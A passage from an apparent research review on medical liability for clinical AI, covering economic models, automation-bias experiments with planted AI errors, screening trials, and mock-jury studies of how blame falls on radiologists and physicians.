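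Even so, the model implies a risk for the accountable clinician. Explanations shift liability from the manufacturer to the doctor, so Wei and colleagues expect manufacturers to value them once their products are accurate enough to be certified. The manufacturer would remain liable mainly for misleading explanations. If the CT tool explained every result but the queue left no time to read the explanations, the radiologist would take on more liability without gaining any control.

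### Biased users and unequal accuracy

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a user who makes the final decision with an AI's advice. A monopoly manufacturer chooses the AI's accuracy and price. The user then decides whether to buy it and how hard to think about the case, an effort that courts can't observe. If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, making them fully liable gives the best result. They think hard enough and are willing to pay more for an accurate AI, which rewards the manufacturer for improving it. In the hospital example, a strictly liable hospital would pay up to €400,000 a year more for the better model, which costs €50,000 per hospital to provide.

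Automation bias breaks this chain because users who overestimate the AI think too little about each case, and the manufacturer can exploit their mistake by choosing the wrong level of accuracy. Suppose a hospital believes that the CT tool misses three bleeds a year when it actually misses 20. The hospital would cancel the second reading because it would expect that reading to prevent only €180,000 of harm.

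Moving some of the liability to the manufacturer can then help, but not always. It gives the manufacturer a direct stake in errors, but the user has less to lose and so less reason to think carefully. Obidzinski and Oytana find that the balance depends on how users' beliefs about accuracy change as the AI improves. Their model treats the buyer and the user as one person who can pay any damages, whereas in a hospital, managers buy the tool and a radiologist uses it.

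Strict liability can lead a manufacturer to build a better AI but sell it to fewer people at a higher price, which undoes part of the benefit. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) gives a numerical example in which users become less attentive as an AI needs their help less often. Strict liability leads the manufacturer to build the more autonomous AI, which has the lowest total cost to society. But the manufacturer then earns most by raising the price and selling only to the three quarters of users who understand how inattentive they are.

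Liability can also change which patients benefit. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models the US federal rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms. In the model, an AI firm serves two groups of patients, and improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A physician is liable if the AI is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and she follows its wrong recommendation for a patient in that group.

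When liability is low, the physician consults the AI less often for disadvantaged patients, so a rule meant to protect them reduces their access to it. When liability is higher, the firm invests more in accuracy for this group, or makes the AI equally accurate for both, and the physician's use of it for disadvantaged patients recovers. Requiring equal accuracy by law can harm both groups, partly because the firm may comply by lowering accuracy for the advantaged group. Luan and colleagues leave out malpractice, so their results do not show how a physician would respond to liability for every missed bleed. They do show that a physician's liability may have to be high before it influences the firm that designs the AI.

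*Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) analyses the care taken by AI producers and users under strict liability, negligence and hybrids in which each side faces a different rule. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) considers a customer who cannot tell from a report whether a capable human oversaw it. The provider can make its claim of human oversight credible by promising to pay if the work fails. If the customer could prove only half of all failures, the promised payment would have to be at least twice the loss.

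Such a promise is worth only as much as the provider can pay and a court will enforce. In Bauer's model, if insurers withdraw cover for long enough, courts may stop enforcing large promises, and they do not resume when cover returns. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calibrated the model instead of estimating it from data, and knows of no court that has yet accepted the legal argument it depends on. The model covers expert services in general, but a company that sells remote readings of CT scans would face the same difficulty in proving that its radiologists look at the scans.

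### What the models leave out

Contracts can reverse the results. If the ten hospitals agree to indemnify the manufacturer, they pay for the model's misses and the manufacturer no longer saves €4 million by improving it. The manufacturer will still improve the model if the hospitals recognise the better version and pay more for it, but a hospital that underestimates the miss rate may not pay more. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), advises hospitals to take advantage of favourable conditions in the market for health care AI. Models with a monopolist or perfect competition rarely include this kind of bargaining power. *Market for artificial intelligence in health care and compensation for medical errors* (Chopard and Musy, 2023) comes closer, with two competing producers whose systems differ in accuracy.

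The simplest model assumes that courts make no mistakes, so it does not predict defensive medicine. When Shavell allows for courts misjudging care, people tend to take more than the best amount to be safe. A hospital might pay €200,000 for a third reading that catches one more bleed but prevents only €100,000 of harm. Doctors who fear lawsuits may instead do less, by refusing high-risk patients, and a model that counts only accidents leaves out the harm to people who go untreated.

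Many injured patients never claim. If only one miss in ten led to a payment, the better model would cost the manufacturer €500,000 and save it only €400,000 in damages, so the manufacturer would not buy it. Premiums based on claims would also fail to encourage a second reading, because it would save each hospital's insurer only €120,000. Shavell's solution is to multiply damages by ten in successful claims. That would be hard to justify to a hospital that had done nothing to hide its mistakes, and an audit that counted the misses would work better.

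Claims are also expensive. Shavell cites American estimates, now more than 20 years old, that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that reaches a victim. At that rate, paying patients €4 million under manufacturer strict liability would cost another €4 million. The total would rise to €10.5 million, slightly more than under negligence, but the patients would be compensated, whereas under negligence careful hospitals would in theory face no successful claims.

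Human control has no value of its own in these calculations. Suppose a second program could replace the second reader and catch the same 12 bleeds for €50,000 a hospital. The annual total would fall by €1.5 million, so by the measure of cost plus expected harm the hospitals should switch, even though no human would then look at the scans. Anyone who thinks a person should be able to explain a diagnosis to the patient, or refuse to follow the machine, has to add that requirement from outside the model and decide how much it is worth.

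## What experiments show about clinicians who check AI

The ten-hospital example assumed that a radiologist's second reading would catch most of the bleeds the AI missed. The accountable-human regime depends on a similar assumption, because a clinician's approval protects patients only if she notices when the AI is wrong. Researchers can test whether clinicians notice by showing them wrong AI output. Most such experiments find automation bias, but estimates of its strength vary widely.

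### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, a text-generating program known as a large language model (LLM). Half saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

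About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians exposed to errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. These averages include the three cases without errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. But the comparison group had good advice, so part of the gap reflects help that the exposed physicians did not get.

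In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI, which gave a baseline for measuring the harm from wrong AI results. In the others, the radiologists saw results that supposedly came from an AI program but that the researchers had made up, including 12 wrong ones.

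Four of the wrong results labelled a cancer as normal. Without AI, the radiologists missed these cancers in an estimated 2.7% of readings. When shown the wrong result, they missed them in 20.7% to 33.0% of readings, depending on how the researchers presented it. The other eight wrong results labelled a healthy patient's image as abnormal, and unnecessary recommendations for a CT scan rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. The analysis covers only five radiologists, because a sixth detected the deception, and all six are among the paper's authors.

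*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
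|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

### Why some studies find so little harm

In a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. They became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in only 0.6% of observations, and 0.2% met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong result. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a higher rate. Medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice fixed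 a wrong judgement in only 29.

Such figures differ from the mammography results largely because researchers count different things. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then could revise their answers after seeing those from CORA, an LLM that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

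Physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions (3%). But when the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 decisions (35%). The 3% figure helps a hospital estimate total harm, but the 35% figure is more relevant to the missed bleed, where the tool has already erred and the patient depends on the radiologist to catch the mistake. An accurate tool can therefore cause little harm overall even if the people checking it miss many of its errors.

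### Explanations and citations

The economic model of explainability is based on the assumption that a good explanation helps a diligent doctor detect a wrong result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and CT or MRI images. The researchers randomly gave the radiologists either no AI support or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an LLM that can interpret images: a diagnosis without an explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning.

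GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI. The plain diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list of alternative diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about 30% of the time with the plain diagnosis or the step-by-step reasoning, but 80% with the list. A list may seem carefully considered even when its first entry is wrong.

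Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues statistically adjusted for this difference, but disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three kinds of output were right or all three were wrong.

Older experiments were less encouraging. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from a systematically biased AI. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 when an image showed the part of the X-ray the AI had relied on. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations containing a fair number of errors still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

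Citations carry a similar risk. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good or bad citations at random, and a physician whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously. Even so, a citation seems to help only if the physician reads it critically, which takes time.

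### Clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without an LLM. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% with conventional resources alone, a difference that was not significant. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources, so the physicians with access to it missed most of its advantage.

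Several of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 70 American physicians. The physician and the AI each analysed a case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both sets of diagnoses. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it.

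For these tasks, there is no evidence that a human check improved on the AI's average accuracy. This doesn't mean hospitals could leave out the physician, because in the trials somebody had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work. A physician may also correct some of the AI's errors and introduce others, leaving the average unchanged. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36% after the physician consulted the AI for a second opinion.

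*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 cases for injuries to a knee ligament. AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors. A hospital would be right to adopt such a tool, but its clinicians would still need help noticing when it was wrong.

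### Large trials of AI-supported breast screening

The best results for human review come from mammography. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

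Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, and false alarms barely increased. In results published in January 2026, doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, which suggests that radiologists did not miss more cancers when they relied on the software.

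In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women and 119 radiologists in the PRAIM study, published in *Nature Medicine*. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Radiologists could choose whether to use the AI, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. The software's safety net prompted radiologists to look again when they had marked as normal an image that it rated highly suspicious, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A similar function could have given the radiologist in the overruled-alert case another chance to find the bleed.

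These results are compatible with automation bias. The trials measured how well whole screening programmes worked, while the experiments with planted errors measured what happened when the AI failed. If the AI seldom fails and directs attention to the right images, patients can benefit even though radiologists miss some failures. Screening also has features that emergency departments often lack, such as one standard type of image, agreed thresholds, a second reader for selected cases and a registry that later reveals missed cancers.

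### Changing who is responsible

Few experiments vary accountability and measure what clinicians then do. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review from December 2025, found only three studies of physicians and AI that explored malpractice and four that explored liability.

The most direct test comes from Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. Their analysis covered 96 licensed physicians recruited through a Chinese online platform. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise the diagnosis. Liu and Wu randomly assigned the physicians to four groups, which received different statements and prompts about responsibility.

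| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No special arrangement | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% |
| Reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Making physicians fully responsible did not improve their diagnoses. Physicians under equal responsibility scored lower, which could be due to chance, but they were also significantly worse at judging how likely they were to be right. Liu and Wu suggest that these physicians may each have left part of the work to the AI, but did not measure this. Reminders at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points compared with the group with no special arrangement.

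These results are a problem for any law that relies on a signature to make clinicians careful. But each group had only 24 physicians, and nobody faced a real lawsuit or disciplinary hearing. Physicians also saw no reminder when their first diagnosis matched the AI's, because the system moved directly to the next patient. A reminder of this kind might help with the overruled alert, but not with the missed bleed in the CT case, where the radiologist and the tool agree.

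Bernstein and colleagues varied accountability in another way, telling radiologists in some sessions that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file and in one session that it would be deleted. When the result was to stay on file, radiologists followed false alarms more often (86.0% against 80.5%). They also missed more of the cancers that the AI had called normal (33.0% against 26.7%), but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when its result is kept on file.

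This resembles the strategic agreement in the model by Wei and colleagues, in which a doctor follows the machine because doing so limits her liability. It also points to a possible drawback of the logs that patients need as evidence. A log showing that a radiologist overruled a correct alert would help the patient prove her case, but knowing that such a log would exist might make radiologists more reluctant to overrule a wrong alert. The experiment involved five radiologists and no real legal risk, so it can only suggest this effect.

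Neither study varied who would pay damages, so neither shows whether physicians would check AI less carefully if the manufacturer were strictly liable, or more carefully if a hospital's premiums depended on the claims against it.

### Measures that improve checking

#### Stated accuracy and warnings

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

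The researchers introduced the general figure and the case-by-case warnings together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. The warnings averaged the assessments of three different LLMs, which means physicians were partly relying on other programs to tell them when to be suspicious. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, physicians might get no warning.

#### Reading first without AI

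Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between physicians who assessed cases before seeing the AI's opinion and those who saw it first. Those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial did not test whether an independent first reading protects against automation bias when the AI's advice is bad, as many radiologists would expect. Reading both before and after seeing the AI's output may also affect how jurors assign blame, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

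The order of work affected the AI too. In a sample of cases, its output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. An AI that checks a radiologist's report should therefore analyse the scan before it receives the report.

#### Marking images and hiding doubtful output

In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, drawing a box around suspicious areas reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though the missed cancers had no box. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may have contributed.

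Another option is to withhold output that is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated that this could reduce automation bias by 41.7% in their study of knee injuries, but a hospital would need a reliable way to predict which outputs would mislead.

#### Forced delay and selective referral

Evidence on making people wait for AI advice comes largely from outside medicine. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online participants to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Participants relied less on wrong advice when they had to wait for the AI's advice, request it or decide first than when they were given ordinary explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar obstacles for riskier clinical decisions,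 as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Selective referral to a human has stronger support because the Swedish trial used a form of it. In that trial, however, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. An autonomous CT reader that referred only doubtful scans to a radiologist would go further, because nobody would see the scans it classified with high confidence, including any it got wrong.

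### Skill after routine use

A clinician who checks AI also has to stay good at the task without it. Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI for finding polyps during colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after.

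The endoscopists were experienced, so they are unlikely to have lost their skill within three months. They may instead have become used to a program pointing things out and searched less actively when it was off. Either way, patients examined without AI would be worse off. But the study was observational, and other changes during those months, such as heavier workloads or different patients, could explain some of the fall.

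*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, published in June 2026, still describes the evidence on long-term effects as scarce, and notes that recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the gains in detection that randomised trials reported. Xu and colleagues distinguish between losing a skill and failing to acquire it in training, and consider the evidence for both to be at an early stage. For the CT department, the second may be the greater risk. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans alone can probably recover her habits, but a trainee who has always had the tool may never have learned to find a thin bleed without it.

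### From simulated cases to busy wards

Simulated tasks let researchers control what the AI gets wrong, which would be unethical with real patients. Researchers also make errors far more common than they would be in a good product, so that they can observe enough of them. The physicians in Pakistan faced errors in half of their cases, whereas the CT tool in the hospital example misses 20 bleeds in 10,000 scans. Frequent errors may put participants on their guard, while a radiologist who has seen the tool get the last thousand scans right has little reason to expect an error on the next one. Experiments could therefore underestimate automation bias in practice.

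Other features of simulations may exaggerate the problem. A physician on a ward can ask the patient another question, repeat a test or call a colleague, and may discover a mistake before it does harm. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks, in which the physician cannot do these things. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a physical simulation with 38 intensive care physicians, but each experiment lasted only about an hour.

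In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice overturned correct judgements about 7% of the time with or without a time limit, although the resulting errors seemed to be larger under time pressure. This comparison was purely descriptive, and because the task was short, it cannot show how a radiologist performs in the tenth hour of a night shift.

Evidence from real clinics is still limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of physicians who had not. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that physicians were not copying the chatbot's text. But the comparison does not show whether a physician would have noticed a mistake in the assessment.

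The models in these trials also become outdated quickly. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems. The findings on how physicians respond to wrong advice will probably stay relevant for longer, although better models may make errors that are harder to spot.

### Tracking and tracing in the experiments

Tracking requires the clinician and the AI together to respond to the relevant medical reasons. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists working alone could see nearly all of the four cancers, so the reason to order a CT scan was visible in the image. They responded to that reason less reliably when they were also shown a wrong AI result, so adding the AI made tracking worse in those cases. In the Swedish screening trial, by contrast, radiologists using AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it.

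Tracing requires someone who understands the system as well as answers for it. Liu and Wu's fully responsible physicians had been told they were accountable, but this did not teach them where GPT-5.2 was likely to fail. The radiologists in the mammography experiment were in a worse position because ten correct suggestions in a row had misled them about the system's reliability. A hospital could unintentionally mislead its radiologists in the same way by introducing a CT tool that works well for months and never telling them which bleeds it misses.

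The physicians who saw accuracy figures and traffic lights came closer to the understanding that tracing requires. In a screening programme, the people who set the thresholds and review missed cancers may understand the system better than any individual radiologist, because they see patterns across thousands of patients. They would also be better able to explain why it failed, provided that the programme makes somebody answerable for those decisions.

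## What mock-jury studies and surveys show about blame

The physicians in Liu and Wu's experiment were responsible only because the researchers told them so. In a real malpractice case, a judge or jury would decide whether a physician had taken enough care, and courts have so far had few chances to decide this for clinical AI. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that experts see few established precedents for how AI might change liability in a field such as radiology. Researchers have therefore asked lay people to judge invented cases.

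These studies use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a case. Researchers write several versions that differ in one or two details, such as whether an AI tool flagged the scan, but keep the patient's injury the same. Each participant reads one version, assigned at random. If participants blame the physician more often in one version than in another, the changed detail is the likely reason. Real lawsuits differ in too many ways to allow this comparison.

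### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

The study closest to the CT case appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* on 22 May 2025. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave 1,334 people a case in which a radiologist was being sued. In the version given to 652 people, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient had suffered irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read about a missed lung cancer and a patient who had died. Bernstein described the participants as "everyday people", not radiologists, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

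Participants said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff (the patient or the family). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for all five versions of each case.

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, lung cancer |
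|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Bettelheim quotes the 72.9% and 78.7% but not the figures for a radiologist working alone, which were already above 50%. The AI's correct alert added a statistically significant 16.6 percentage points in the bleed case (p = 0.01) and 13.5 points in the cancer case.

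When the AI had also missed the abnormality, its mistake did not affect the radiologist's defence. In the CT case, the radiologist who agreed with the tool's wrong result could therefore expect roughly the same treatment from these participants as without the tool. The radiologist who overruled the correct alert would do considerably worse.

#### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

If the AI had cleared the scan, the researchers disclosed its false omission rate, which is the share of scans it clears that are abnormal. If the AI had flagged the scan, they disclosed its false discovery rate, which is the share of its alerts that are false.

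A good tool can have a high false discovery rate. Suppose that 200 of a hospital's 10,000 scans contain a bleed. The tool flags 180 of these, and it also flags 180 of the 9,800 scans without a bleed. It has found 90% of the bleeds and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the other scans, but half of its 360 alerts are false. Its false omission rate is about 0.2%, because 20 of the 9,640 scans it cleared contain a bleed.

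In the bleed case, disclosing that half of the alerts were false reduced the share siding with the plaintiff from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was not significantly different from the share without AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, disclosing its 1% false omission rate reduced the share from 50.0% to 34.0%. The reductions in the cancer case were 5.6 and 7.1 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people reading each version.

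Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and have more sympathy for a radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits the false alerts well. The false omission rate allows another explanation. A juror told that the rate is 1% also learns that the AI is right 99% of the time when it clears a scan, so participants may have thought it reasonable to trust the tool. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but a defence lawyer would stress the tool's errors under the first and its reliability under the second.

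### Reading the scan twice

A study by the same research group, published in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, tested whether the order of work affects blame. According to Penn State, 282 participants read about the missed brain bleed. In every version, the AI correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed. Some participants read that the radiologist looked at the images once, after seeing the alert. The others read that the radiologist looked at them before receiving the AI's result and again afterwards.

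Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who read the scan once had not met the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study. Reading twice may therefore remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI, but the follow-up had no group without AI to confirm this.

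The study did not examine why participants were more lenient. They may have seen the first reading as proof that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion, or they may have given credit for the extra effort. The extra reading did not help the patient, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times. The result applies only to cases where the AI flags a bleed and the radiologist overrules it, because neither version described an AI that also missed the bleed.

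Mock-jury studies cannot show whether a double reading catches more bleeds. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that the best test is to have radiologists read the same cases under different arrangements, which takes a lot of time and money. If such a test found no diagnostic benefit, hospitals that adopted double reading would be paying only for a better legal defence.

### The chemotherapy experiments

The first experiment of this kind concerned treatment rather than diagnosis. Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law favours standard care and might therefore punish physicians who followed unconventional AI advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a test of this concern, conducted in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of American adults.

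In one study's vignette, a physician treats a woman with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely uses an approved system called Oncology-AI. The system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less blame.

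Tobia and colleagues compared four ways people might judge physicians who use AI. People might favour physicians who follow the AI, those who give standard care, or those who do both, or they might leave the choice to the physician's discretion. The results best fitted the third possibility, in which following the AI and giving standard care both count in the physician's favour.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, later repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while American juries weigh testimony from experts each side hires.

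| AI's advice and physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose advised and given | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose advised and given | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| High dose advised, standard dose given | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose advised, high dose given | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

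In the 2020 sample, a physician who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the high dose. A physician who gave the high dose also scored about 1.2 points higher if the AI had recommended it. Giving the standard dose rather than the high one raised the score by only about 0.7 points, so agreeing with the AI affected these participants' ratings more than following established practice did.

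Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among American adults three years later, and regard this as a successful replication. But the effect of the AI's support had shrunk to about 0.4 points. Attitudes may have changed as people became familiar with AI, or the two samples may have differed. The German physicians were more lenient than either group of lay people. They also rated following the AI's advice about equally reasonable whether the dose was standard or not, which suggests that expert witnesses would not necessarily be more sceptical of AI than jurors. However, the analysis covered only 248 physicians, all from academic hospitals, who may have less experience of court work than court-appointed experts.

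### Where the experiments agree and differ

Both research groups found that people judge a physician more harshly for rejecting AI advice that turns out to be right. They differ on whether agreeing with wrong advice protects her. Tobia and colleagues concluded that a physician could reduce her liability by accepting standard advice, but they compared her only with physicians who rejected advice. The radiology study also included a version without AI, and agreeing with the AI made no significant difference compared with that version. In the chemotherapy case, accepting the advice may therefore have only spared the physician the penalty for rejecting it.

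The tasks also differ in how easily the error can be seen afterwards. No one can see the correct dose by looking at the patient's file, so following a good system may seem sensible even after it has failed, whereas a missed bleed is visible on the scan once somebody points to it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to convince jurors who can see an abnormality for themselves that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. The paper connects this with hindsight bias. The problem existed long before clinical AI, but an AI alert probably makes it worse, because the radiologist signed the report after the alert had pointed to the bleed.

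All of these experiments also involve a harmed patient, so a physician who rejects the AI's advice has always rejected good advice. When a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alert, nobody is injured and nobody sues. The studies therefore measure how people judge a physician who was wrong to disagree with the AI, and cannot show how they would judge a radiologist's general practice of questioning it.

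### From a vignette to a verdict

Bettelheim's article refers to "mock juries", but participants responded individually to a written case, whereas real jurors deliberate. If most jurors already side with the patient, discussion might strengthen that majority, or one juror who knows how often such tools raise false alarms might change the others' minds.

Real jurors also hear expert witnesses. One might testify that the bright patch looked exactly like a common flaw in the image, and another that any competent radiologist would have ordered a second scan. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that they left out such testimony, and suggest testing whether lay people tend to believe the expert who favours the AI. The large effect of a single sentence about error rates suggests that testimony could matter a great deal.

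Inattentive participants are another difficulty with online studies. Of the 2,060 people who completed the 2020 experiment, the researchers excluded 693 who failed questions checking whether they had understood the case. Including them did not change the main results.

Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. Tobia and colleagues argue that jurors' attitudes still influence what a patient receives, because lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. In England a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury, so studies of lay people are a weaker guide there.

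The physician is the only defendant in the vignettes. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) notes that liability is also likely to influence the hospitals that introduce AI tools and the developers who create them. A participant who thought the hospital had given its radiologists too little time could not find against it, whereas surveys let people choose among more defendants.

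### Whom the public and physicians would hold liable

An American survey published in 2021 asked the public and physicians who should be liable for an error in care delivered with AI. Respondents could hold more than one party liable.

| Party that should be liable | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| The vendor | 32.9% | 43.8% |
| The health care organisation | 22.6% | 29.2% |

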